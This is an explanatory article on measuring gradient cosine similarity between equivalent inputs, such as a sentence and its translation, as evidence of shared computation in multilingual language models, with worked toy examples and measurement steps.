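# Gradient similarity between equivalent inputs as evidence of shared computation in neural networks

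## What it would mean for a network to share computation between inputs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Many are trained on several languages at once, and a model trained on English and French can answer questions in both. We can't tell from its answers whether it uses one mechanism for both languages or has learned the same thing twice. Gradient similarity is one way to investigate this. Researchers give the network the same content in two forms, such as a sentence and its translation, compute how training on each would change the network, and compare the changes.

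Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines whether Claude contains a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running side by side, or whether the languages have a common core. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features (internal patterns that researchers can match to a concept) became active for smallness and oppositeness, and the answer came out in the language of the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and likewise found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers.

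The evidence from grammar is more mixed. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the circuit for subject-verb agreement across 29 languages and five model families. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Models often reuse some of this circuit from one language to the next, especially when both languages mark the agreement. How much of the circuit counts as shared depends on the definition of sharing.

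### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the weights are organized into a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, combines them with its weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations.

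*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its experiments with sentence pairs such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin". Given "Alice Brown was born in", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the error in this prediction, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). If the model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave "Berlin" 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

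The gradient for a given input is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each measuring how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The English and Spanish sentences each have their own gradient, but both lists have the same length because they come from the same network. In the small transformers of Blum and colleagues, that length is about 2 million numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths.

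### Three things that "sharing" can mean

Almost any bilingual model uses one set of parameters for both languages, so saying that the languages share parameters explains very little. A transformer applies every weight in its body to every input, so the Spanish sentence passes through the same layers as the English one. The main exception is the embedding, a starting list of numbers that the network looks up for each token. The words "born" and "nació" have separate embeddings, while "Berlin" has the same one in both sentences.

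Mixture-of-experts models are a larger exception. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so two sentences can use different weights. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the routing of passages in a dozen languages with the routing of the same passages in English. The routes differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones, most clearly in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Models also did better on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to the English routing. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that models rely more on language-specific experts for languages with little training data, and perform worse in those languages.

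In an ordinary transformer, then, sharing has to mean more than use. It can mean any of the following:

- *Shared weights*: the same weights matter for both inputs, so that changing one of them would change the output for both.
- *Shared activations*: the network computes the same intermediate values for both inputs.
- *Transfer*: training on one input improves the network's performance on the other.

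In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measure transfer by taking one very small training step on one input and checking whether the loss on another input falls. They show that, for such small steps, the loss falls exactly when the cosine between the two gradients is positive. The gradient cosine is therefore a direct measure of transfer, but only for a single tiny step. Concluding that the two inputs share weights or activations requires a further argument.

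A toy network with three weights is enough to show how the three differ. Suppose the network receives the English sentence as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and the Spanish sentence as (0, 1). It multiplies the first number by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, adds the products to get an intermediate value *h*, and multiplies *h* by a third weight *c* to get its output. All three weights are 2, so *h* is 2 and the output is 4 for both sentences. The correct output is 6, and the loss is the square of the error.

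The activation *h* is the same for both sentences, but *c* is the only weight that affects the result for both. The English sentence multiplies *b* by 0, so changing *b* can't affect its result, and the same is true of *a* for the Spanish sentence. In the order (*a*, *b*, *c*), the English gradient is (−8, 0, −8) and the Spanish gradient is (0, −8, −8), so their cosine is 0.5. Training on English would help with Spanish, but only through *c*.

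Now suppose the correct output for the Spanish sentence is 2 instead of 6. The forward computation doesn't change, so *h* is still 2 for both sentences and both outputs still depend on *c*. But raising *c* from 2 to 2.1 lowers the English loss from 4 to 3.24 and raises the Spanish loss from 4 to 4.84, and the cosine between their gradients is −0.5. The sentences share an activation and a weight, but training on one makes the other worse. Sentences can also share a weight without sharing an activation. If *b* is 1, *h* is 2 for English and 1 for Spanish, and both outputs still depend on *c*.

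Real networks show the same separations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own input and output positions. One addition routine could have served both pairs. After training, the researchers froze the weights and searched for the subset that the network needed to add each pair. The two subsets hardly overlapped. When they deleted the weights needed for the first pair, a recurrent network (one that processes its input in repeated steps) got 2% of the first sums right and 100% of the second. A plain feedforward network got 20% and 94%. The networks had learned addition twice, and whether two tasks used the same weights depended more on the positions of the inputs and outputs than on the operation. These are tiny networks doing arithmetic, but the finding gives some reason to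 doubt that a network will merge two languages merely because they express the same content, since languages with different vocabularies also enter the network at different places.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, that models with no common weights can have similar activations. They trained separate models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. A rotation fitted on 10,000 sentence pairs mapped one model's activations for a sentence onto another model's activations for its translation surprisingly well. Because the activations match only after the rotation, one model's weights could not have worked directly on the other model's activations.

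Wu and colleagues also tested how much transfer in their bilingual models depended on shared weights. They trained the models on a language-inference task in English only and tested them in French, Russian and Chinese. Giving each language its own copy of the lowest three of the eight layers lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average, and separate copies of the lowest six lowered it by 22.6 points. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered it by only about one point. Shared weights do not guarantee a benefit, though. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) documents languages whose gradients conflict inside a single model, and links the conflict to the model's performance in each language.

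To fully share computation between two inputs, a network must compute the same intermediate activations for both and then process them with the same weights. Such sharing does not always lead to transfer, as the toy network shows, although one would expect it to.

### Equivalent inputs

A network should process two sentences about different things differently, so a low gradient cosine between them proves little. Equivalent inputs have the same content and differ only in form, so if the network still processes them differently, the form is the reason. The less exact the equivalence, the more a difference in processing could be due to content instead.

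Cloned languages are the strictest case of equivalent inputs. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made one by duplicating a model's vocabulary, so that every English token has a twin with a new symbol. Some of the training text uses the original tokens and the rest uses the twins. The two languages have the same grammar, meanings and statistics, and their sentences match token for token. Schäfer and colleagues treat generalisation between clones as a rough upper bound on generalisation between real languages. The bound can be low. The average gradient cosine between cloned sentences was 0.07 in one of their models and 0.53 in another, which was trained on a different mix of the two languages.

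Translations are less exact. "Was born" is two words and "nació" is one, so tokens can't be matched one to one, and Bandarkar and colleagues had to average their routing measurements over whole passages. Translation also leaves traces of the source language. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) criticise Chinese test sets translated mechanically from English for their stiff phrasing and many foreign names that are obscure to Chinese readers. The synthetic languages of Blum and colleagues fall between clones and translations. By default, the two languages' sentence templates share no tokens, but the names, cities and years are identical.

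Paraphrases are the loosest kind of equivalent input. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, use pairs such as "Bach was born in the city of" and "The birth city of Bach is". Paraphrases can differ in emphasis or in what they take for granted, and Ifergan and colleagues found that models' performance varied across paraphrases even within one language. Paraphrases also tend to share words, here "Bach" and "city", and those words alone can make their gradients somewhat similar.

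### Why it matters whether languages share

A model that stores a fact once and expresses it in whichever language the question uses can use in Hindi what it learned in English, whereas a model that stores a copy per language has to learn the fact again in each one. Ifergan and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each on facts in 13 languages. On average the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all thirteen. Much of their knowledge was evidently available only in some languages.

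Whether a network shares computation between inputs also determines whether corrections carry over from one to another. Someone who updates the name of the British prime minister in English would want the Chinese answer to change too. Ifergan and colleagues tested this by editing a fact in one language and checking whether the edit showed up in others. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of their models, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit crossed between scripts only 8.4% of the time. Matching answers are therefore poor evidence of a common mechanism, since a network can store separate copies of the same fact.

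Later work points the same way. Hu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in Chinese to Llama-3-8B, with a success rate of 63% on Chinese questions and 20% on English ones. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. With AlphaEdit, one of the three editing methods they tried, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. However, failed edits do not prove that the model stores a fact separately for each language, because an editing method writes to layers that its user chose in advance, and as Verma and colleagues point out, the fact need not be stored there.

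Comparing gradients is a way to test for shared computation without an edit. The test relies on the inference that if two inputs produce similar gradients, the network processes both with similar parameters, which Blum and colleagues state as an intuition behind their own measurements.

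## What the cosine of two gradients compares

Whether that inference is sound depends on what goes into a gradient. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. The gradient with respect to one matrix for one token has a simple form, and the gradient for a whole sentence is a sum of such terms.

### The gradient of one weight matrix

A weight matrix *W* turns a list of activations *x* into a new list *y*. In symbols, *y* = *Wx*. Each number in *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and one row of *W* holds the weights for that sum. If both lists have two numbers, *W* has four weights:

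y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂

y₂ = W₂₁x₁ + W₂₂x₂

The later layers turn *y* into a prediction, which has a loss. The backward signal *d* is the derivative of that loss with respect to *y*. It has one number for each number in *y*, so d₁ is the rate at which the loss changes as y₁ increases.

Suppose W₁₂ rises by a tiny amount ε. That weight multiplies x₂, so y₁ rises by εx₂ and y₂ stays the same. The loss then changes by d₁ times that rise, or εd₁x₂. The gradient entry for W₁₂ is therefore d₁x₂, and by the same reasoning the entry for the weight in row *i* and column *j* is dᵢxⱼ. The whole gradient is a multiplication table with *d* down the side and *x* along the top. This table is the outer product of *d* and *x*, written dxᵀ.

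For the loss on a predicted token, the backward signal starts as the predicted probabilities minus a list that has 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same expression with the sign reversed, because it differentiates the log-probability instead of the loss. Suppose a model has only three possible ways to finish "Alice Brown was born in", and gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.5, "Paris" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.2. If the text continues with "Berlin", the signal is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Raising the score of "Berlin" would lower the loss, and raising either of the other scores would increase it. If the model had given "Berlin" 0.99, all three numbers would be close to zero, so tokens that a model already predicts well add little to the gradient.

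Backpropagation computes the signals for earlier layers by working backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights in turn. In a transformer, attention lets later tokens use information from earlier ones, so the backward signal at "Alice" includes the effect of "Alice" on the prediction of "Berlin" several words later.

### A product of two cosines

A second input has its own activations *x′* and backward signal *d′*, and so its own gradient d′x′ᵀ. The inner product of two lists, written with a dot, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both lists. For the two gradients, the entry in row *i* and column *j* contributes dᵢxⱼ × d′ᵢx′ⱼ, which is the same as (dᵢd′ᵢ) × (xⱼx′ⱼ). Adding up all the rows and columns gives (d·d′)(x·x′). The length of dxᵀ is likewise the length of *d* times the length of *x*, so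 the cosine splits in the same way:

cos(dxᵀ, d′x′ᵀ) = cos(d, d′) × cos(x, x′)

If the activations are *x* = (1, 2) and *x′* = (2, 1), their inner product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 0.8. If the backward signals are *d* = (1, 1) and *d′* = (1, 0), their inner product is 1 and their lengths are √2 and 1, so their cosine is 0.707. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.566.

Computing the cosine from the full matrices gives the same result. The first gradient has rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), and the second has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Their inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the product of their lengths is √10 × √5 ≈ 7.07, so the cosine is 4 / 7.07 ≈ 0.566.

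Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015) already used this factorisation in *Deep Fishing* to compare images by their gradients in an image-recognition network. One of the gradients had around 36 million entries, and they never had to write it out. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, prove the inner-product version again for pairs of tokens at the output layer of a language model.

Neither the activation cosine nor the backward-signal cosine can exceed 1 in absolute value, so a gradient cosine of 0.9 means that both are at least 0.9 in absolute value. Both could be negative, since their product would still be positive. A gradient cosine of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it can come from cosines of 1 and 0.5, in either order, or from two cosines of about 0.71. Distinguishing these cases requires computing the two cosines separately.

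In the toy network with three weights, the formula gives a cosine of 0 for the gradients of the first-layer weights, *a* and *b*, because the English input (1, 0) and the Spanish input (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. For the weight *c*, the cosine is 1 because the activation entering *c* is 2 for both inputs and the backward signal is the same. The cosine for the whole network is 0.5, between these two values, because it pools both layers.

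The same rule applies to the embedding if *x* is a vector with 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. The activation cosine is then 1 for two copies of the same token and 0 for any two different tokens. The embedding gradients of "born" and "nació" therefore have a cosine of 0, however the network processes the words.

### What activations alone leave out

Many comparisons between languages, including the rotation experiment of Wu and colleagues, use only activations. They include the formula's cos(x, x′) term but not cos(d, d′). The network may have similar activations for both inputs but use them differently in later layers.

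Suppose an English word has the activations (1, 0.1) and its Spanish counterpart has (1, −0.1), where the second number marks the language. The cosine of these activations is 0.98. The next matrix keeps the first number and multiplies the second by 20, so its output *y* is (1, 2) for English and (1, −2) for Spanish. Two units follow, one computing y₁ + y₂ and the other y₁ − y₂, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's output is their sum. The English word activates only the first unit and the Spanish word only the second, and the network outputs 3 for both. The derivative of the output with respect to *y* is (1, 1) for English and (1, −1) for Spanish, which are at right angles. The gradient cosine for the matrix is 0 because each word activates a different unit, even though the activations entering the matrix are nearly identical and the network's outputs are the same.

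Real language models also give identical inputs different backward signals. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) examined the embedding gradient of the word "not" in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The embedding of "not" is always the same, so only the backward signal can vary. The inner product of the gradients from "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", both of which followed from the sentence before them, was 0.34. It was −0.12 between "I do not like him" and "I do not hate burying myself in books", which contradicted the sentence before it. When the other "not" came from the phrase "not only", it was −0.05. Inner products, unlike cosines, also depend on the lengths of the gradients, but Yeh and colleagues report that those lengths were comparable in all four sentences.

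There is also some evidence that the backward signal adds useful information. Gordo and colleagues found that gradients were consistently better than activations as descriptions of images on two standard classification benchmarks. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose extra training demonstrations for a robot. A demonstration filmed in the same scene as the target task looks similar to it, but if the robot's action is different, training on it can push the robot's behaviour away from the target. The paper therefore scores each demonstration by the similarity of the activations times the similarity of the errors. With one robot controller, this gave a success rate of 35.3%, against 30.9% for random selection and 27.2% to 30.5% for three methods that choose by similarity. With another controller, the best similarity method came within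 0.1 percentage points of the paper's method. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the errors, because the similarity methods used features from separate models instead of the controller's own activations.

Comparing activations across a whole network also requires choosing how much weight to give each layer. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* that these weights are usually arbitrary. Comparing gradients instead multiplies each layer's activation similarity by the similarity of the backward signals there, so the network's sensitivity determines the weights.

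The gradient cosine is also stricter than the measure Wu and colleagues used, which first rotates one set of activations to fit the other. The cosine compares activations number by number, so it could be near zero for a model that represented Spanish as a rotated copy of English.

### Sentences with many tokens

A transformer applies each weight matrix to every token, so one weight affects the loss through all of them, and the effects add up. If dₜ and xₜ are the backward signal and activations at token *t*, the gradient for the sentence is

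G = d₁x₁ᵀ + d₂x₂ᵀ + d₃x₃ᵀ + …

The inner product of two such sums multiplies out like two brackets in algebra. Every token of one sentence pairs with every token of the other:

G·G′ = the sum, over all *t* and *s*, of (dₜ·d′ₛ)(xₜ·x′ₛ)

If every word is one token, the dot product of the gradients for "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin" has 6 × 5 = 30 terms, one for each pair of words across the two sentences. These pairs include "born" and "nació", "was" and "nació", and "Alice" and "en". A term is large when both the activations and the backward signals of the pair are similar. Because the sum covers every pair, the words don't have to be matched with their translations in advance, and the sentences can have different lengths.

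The words need not come in the same order either. Suppose sentence A has a first token with *x* = (1, 0) and *d* = (1, 0), and a second with *x* = (0, 1) and *d* = (0, 1). Sentence B has the same two tokens in the opposite order. The cosine at each position is 0, but the sums over positions are identical, so the gradient cosine is 1. In a real transformer, changing the word order also changes the activations, because the model encodes position, but it has no other effect on the cosine.

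Terms can also cancel. Let A be a single token with *x* = (1, 0) and *d* = (1, 0), and let B contain an exact match for it plus a second token with *x* = (1, 1) and *d* = (−1, 1). The matching pair contributes 1 and the other pair contributes −1 × 1 = −1, so the total is 0, even though the network treats one token of B exactly as it treats A. A sentence-level cosine near zero can therefore result from strong agreement on some tokens and strong disagreement on others.

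Because a sentence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, the cosine for two sentences is neither a product of two cosines nor an average of the cosines for their tokens. Tokens with larger backward signals count for more, and at the output layer these are the tokens that the model predicted badly. Jeong and colleagues, whose controllers can also have several tokens per observation, replace the activations with their mean, which restores a single product but is only an approximation.

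In the embedding, only pairs of identical tokens contribute to the sum. Every input has the same special markers at its start and end, and the backward signal at a marker depends on the whole sentence, so it can reflect its meaning. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that shared only these markers. The inner product at the two markers was 1.15 between "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", and −0.05 between "I don't like him" and a sentence about someone playing music.

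Sentence length also affects the size of a gradient. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training data for language models, averages the token gradients of a response, and this average gets smaller as the response gets longer. Inner products would therefore favour short responses, so the method uses the cosine. Summing the token gradients would give the same cosine as averaging them, because dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

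### What a training step on one input does to the other

Fort and colleagues' result about tiny training steps follows in two lines of algebra. Call the gradients for inputs A and B *g*(A) and *g*(B). Plain gradient descent on A changes the parameters by −η*g*(A), where the step size η is a small number. By the definition of a gradient, any small change in the parameters changes the loss on B by approximately the inner product of *g*(B) with that change. Substituting the step on A gives

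change in the loss on B ≈ −η *g*(A)·*g*(B)

Training on A therefore lowers the loss on B if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. If the inner product is zero, the loss on B doesn't change to first order, and any remaining change is proportional to η² or smaller. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and call helpful training examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

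In the toy network, the English gradient (−8, 0, −8) and the Spanish gradient (0, −8, −8) have an inner product of 64. With a step size of 0.001, the formula predicts that an English training step lowers the Spanish loss by 0.064, and the actual drop is 0.0637. But with a step size of 0.3, the English step raises *c* from 2 to 4.4, so the Spanish output overshoots to 8.8 and the Spanish loss rises from 4 to 7.84.

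Actual training steps seem to be small enough for the approximation to work. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network of 240,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, tested the same formula on the language model GPT-2 and found that its error was generally below 10%. They also added up the inner products between the gradients of each training text and those of a set of validation texts over the course of training, and included a correction for the curvature of the loss. About 16% of the training texts came out as harmful overall. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

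The cosine measures only the angle between two gradients, but how much a training step on one input affects the other also depends on the gradients' lengths. Two inputs with short gradients and a cosine of 0.9 can affect each other less than two inputs with long gradients and a cosine of 0.2.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update using the history of its gradients. This rescaling can reverse the sign of the effect on B. Suppose *g*(A) = (3, −1) and *g*(B) = (1, 2). Their inner product is 1, so a plain step on A helps B. Adam's first step moves both parameters by almost the same amount, as if *g*(A) were (1, −1). The inner product is then −1, so the step harms B.

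For a model trained with Adam, the gradient cosine describes a hypothetical step of plain gradient descent and may not match what happened in training. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that estimates based on plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions of training examples under Adam, though they also give a figure of 0.74 for a comparison with changes in the model's performance. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam and found it effective.

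Inner products of gradients also have other uses. The inner product of two output gradients is known as the neural tangent kernel, which theorists study in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Pruthi and colleagues trace a model's prediction back to the training examples that influenced it by adding up inner products of loss gradients over saved versions of the model. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls the version that uses only the last saved model GradDot, and its cosine form GradCos. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the prompt asked for a Chinese translation of a story about playing frisbee with a dog, and the influential training text was an article about a singer's career that alternated English and Chinese sentences.

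### From the effect of training to the mechanism

The formula for a training step does not depend on how the network processes A or B, so evidence that the network uses the same mechanism for both of them has to come from elsewhere.

For one token and one weight matrix, the cosine of two gradients is the product of two cosines, one between the activations entering the matrix and one between the gradients of the loss with respect to its output. A product near 1 means that both pairs are similar, unless both cosines are negative. Similarity in both pairs is close to the earlier definition of shared computation, so a high gradient cosine is some evidence of it. For whole sentences it is weaker evidence, because the dot product of the gradients sums over pairs of tokens and can be large without any particular pair matching. Charpiat and colleagues prove that equal gradients imply equal activations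 wherever those activations affect the output, but the proof does not cover transformers, because it requires that a network never reuse a weight within one input and transformers reuse their weights for every token.

The interpretation of the cosine also depends on which quantity one differentiates. Charpiat and colleagues differentiate the network's output rather than its loss, because the gradient of the loss also depends on which answer the training data labels as correct. In the toy network, the output gradients are (2, 0, 2) for English and (0, 2, 2) for Spanish whichever Spanish answer counts as correct, so their cosine stays at 0.5 even where the cosine of the loss gradients fell to −0.5. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post on the theory of neural networks, calls these output gradients "behavioral gradients" and notes that if two inputs have identical activations at some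 layer, their output gradients are identical in all later layers.

Yeh and colleagues measured the average gradient cosine between different news items in each layer of a small network that sorts them by topic. It was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. They concluded from this that the later layers share more of their "logic" between examples. But they did not choose the items to have the same content, so if a sentence and its translation had a cosine of 0.23 in the last layer of such a network, that would be no higher than the average for two different news items.

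## How the measurement is carried out

The measurement takes seven steps, from choosing the inputs to comparing the result with a baseline. Because each step involves choices, two studies of the same network can report very different cosines.

### 1. Choose parallel inputs

Researchers can use any text to compare cloned languages, but they need translations to compare real ones. Schäfer and colleagues took theirs from Europarl, a corpus of translated European Parliament proceedings.

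Both the style and the content of a text can affect the cosine. If a network was trained on novels, training it on any parliamentary speech would push it towards the language of parliament, so two speeches on different subjects can have similar gradients. The unrelated sentences in step 7 should therefore come from the same corpus as the parallel inputs.

### 2. Fix a checkpoint

Both gradients must be computed at the same checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters saved at one point in training. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, must be disabled, or even two runs on the same sentence would give different gradients.

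A network may treat two languages alike early in training and differently later, or the reverse, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold at another. *GradSim* (2023), a method for deciding which languages to train together, averages the cosine over every pass through the training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, search a model's training data for the texts that influenced its predictions. They suspect that the gradients for very common facts are small by the end of training because the model learned those facts early. If so, such facts would contribute little to a sentence's gradient at a late checkpoint.

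### 3. Compute each input's gradient

**Loss or output.** Most studies use the gradient of the loss, because training does. Chang and colleagues also tried the gradients of the correct token's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and of its raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities. They rated each version by how high it ranked a text stating the fact in question, with 1 as the best possible rating. The ratings were 0.295 for the loss, 0.293 for the log-odds and 0.288 for the raw score, so the choice hardly mattered. For a single answer token, the loss and the log-odds must give the same cosine, because the loss gradient is the log-odds gradient times *p* − 1, and multiplying both gradients by negative numbers doesn't change the angle between them.

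The loss also requires a correct answer. Without one, the gradients for all possible answers can be averaged instead. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) point out in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* that this average is always zero if the gradients are weighted by the probabilities that the network gives the answers. For example, if the network gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.5, "Paris" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.2, the backward signals for the three answers are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), and their weighted average is (0, 0, 0). Tang and colleagues therefore flatten the probabilities before averaging, by taking the square root of each one and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

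Schäfer and colleagues compute the gradient from the loss on every token of the sentence, as a training step does. Blum and colleagues use only the token that states the answer, such as "Berlin". Using every token measures how training on the whole sentence would carry over to the other language, including what the network would learn about grammar and style, while using only the answer token isolates the fact.

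Summing over many tokens can also make unrelated texts look similar. When Chang and colleagues looked for the source of a model's prediction that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top results was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". They suspect that many slightly relevant statements in one passage add up to a high score. Even the gradient for a single answer token has more than one term, because the backward signal from that token also reaches the earlier words.

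**Individual examples or batch averages.** A researcher can take a cosine for each pair of sentences, or average the gradients of many sentences in each language and take the cosine of the two averages. Averaging cancels what is specific to individual sentences, so it gives much higher values. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all sentences in both languages share and a part of length 3 that is specific to the sentence and at right angles to everything else. Two sentences then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging 100 sentences in each language shrinks the specific part to a length of 0.3, which raises the cosine to 1/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92 for the same network. Averages can help a researcher decide which languages to train together, but testing whether the network treats a sentence like its translation requires individual pairs.

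Researchers can rescale the gradients much as Adam does before taking the cosine, dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical size (the square root of the average of its past squared values). This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating, and brings the measurement closer to what training does. Chang and colleagues took the typical sizes directly from their optimiser, and their rating rose from 0.266 to 0.300. The match with training isn't exact, because they divide both gradients. To predict how an Adam-style step on one input affects another, one would divide only the first input's gradient.

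**Full gradients or random projections.** Schäfer and colleagues' main model has 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, so one gradient takes up 340 MB at four bytes per number. Comparing a single pair requires only two gradients in memory, but baselines compare each sentence with many others, and storing the gradients of 500 sentences and their translations would take 340 GB. A random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, and it approximately preserves the angles between gradients. At 65,536 numbers per gradient, the 1,000 gradients would take up 262 MB.

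Chang and colleagues designed their method, TrackStar, for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose gradients would take up 32 GB each. It computes a text's gradient as follows:

- It sums the loss gradients over the tokens for all parameters except the token embedding, and divides each entry by its typical size.
- It joins the gradients of every four consecutive layers into larger matrices, keeping the attention weights separate from the other weights. The 32 layers give 16 matrices.
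- It multiplies each matrix by one random matrix on the left and another on the right, which leaves a table of 64 × 64 numbers. The 16 tables contain 65,536 numbers in total.
- It shrinks the directions in which the gradients of many examples are large.
- It rescales the result to length 1, so that the inner product of two results is a cosine.

Multiplying the gradient matrix by a small random matrix on each side saves memory but makes the result less accurate. Reducing a 768 × 768 matrix to 4,096 numbers with a single random matrix would take 2.4 billion entries, whereas the two smaller matrices have 98,304 entries between them. For one token and one weight matrix, the two-sided method in effect estimates the activation cosine and the backward-signal cosine from 64 random numbers each, and such estimates are typically off by about 1/√64, or 0.125, when the true cosine is near zero. The errors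 get smaller when a gradient sums over many tokens and the cosine combines many matrices. Chang and colleagues found that the benefit of keeping more numbers was levelling off at around 65,536 for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the 8-billion model.

Shrinking the common directions also changes what the cosine means. Prompts written from one template, such as "... is located in the following country", have gradients with a large common part, so texts that resemble the template score highly for all of them. Chang and colleagues therefore shrink roughly the 1,000 most prominent directions in the prompts' gradients, which raised their rating from 0.295 to 0.365. This removes some of the similarity that unrelated sentences would otherwise have. Blum and colleagues use this approximation, so their gradient cosines are not on the same scale as those of Schäfer and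 colleagues.

### 4. Group the parameters by component

Researchers should keep the gradients of a model's components separate, because the input embedding and the output matrix behave differently from the rest. The other components include the attention matrices of each layer.

In the input embedding, only the rows of tokens that appear in a sentence have non-zero gradients, which is why "born" and "nació" had a cosine of 0. The same applies to whole sentences if two languages have disjoint vocabularies (no tokens in common). The gradients of an English sentence and a French sentence are then in different rows, so the embedding's cosine is exactly 0, even for cloned languages. Including the embedding can lower the overall cosine a lot. If the other parameters have a cosine of 0.5 and the embedding's gradients have the same norm as all the others combined, the overall cosine is 0.25. When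 the vocabularies are anchored, so that identical tokens have one row for both languages, the embedding's cosine depends on how many tokens the two sentences have in common.

The output matrix also has a row for every token. The gradient of a row is the final activations *h* times the token's backward signal, which is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. So every row has some gradient, including the rows of the other language. If English had only two words, "cat" and "dog", with clones "cat′" and "dog′", a network that distinguishes the two languages might give these four tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) after an English text and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4) after its clone. If "cat" and "cat′" are the correct tokens, the backward signals are (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4), and their cosine is 0.

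A network that can't yet distinguish the languages might predict (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) in both cases. The signals are then (−0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.7, 0.2), and their cosine is −0.52, because training on each language lowers the probability of the other language's words. The output matrix's gradients can therefore have a negative cosine even if *h* is identical for both inputs.

Some models use a single matrix for both input embeddings and output predictions, a practice known as weight tying. The gradient of a tied matrix is the sum of the gradients from its two roles. The cosine for disjoint vocabularies is no longer exactly 0, since the output role affects every row, but it is hard to interpret. For instance, it includes the product of an English sentence's gradient for a French word as an output and a French sentence's gradient for the same word as an input. Lopardo, Harish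 and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, recorded the two parts separately while training a tied model with about 1 billion parameters. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output role accounted for about 70% of the gradient norm. Researchers who compare gradients could separate the two parts in the same way.

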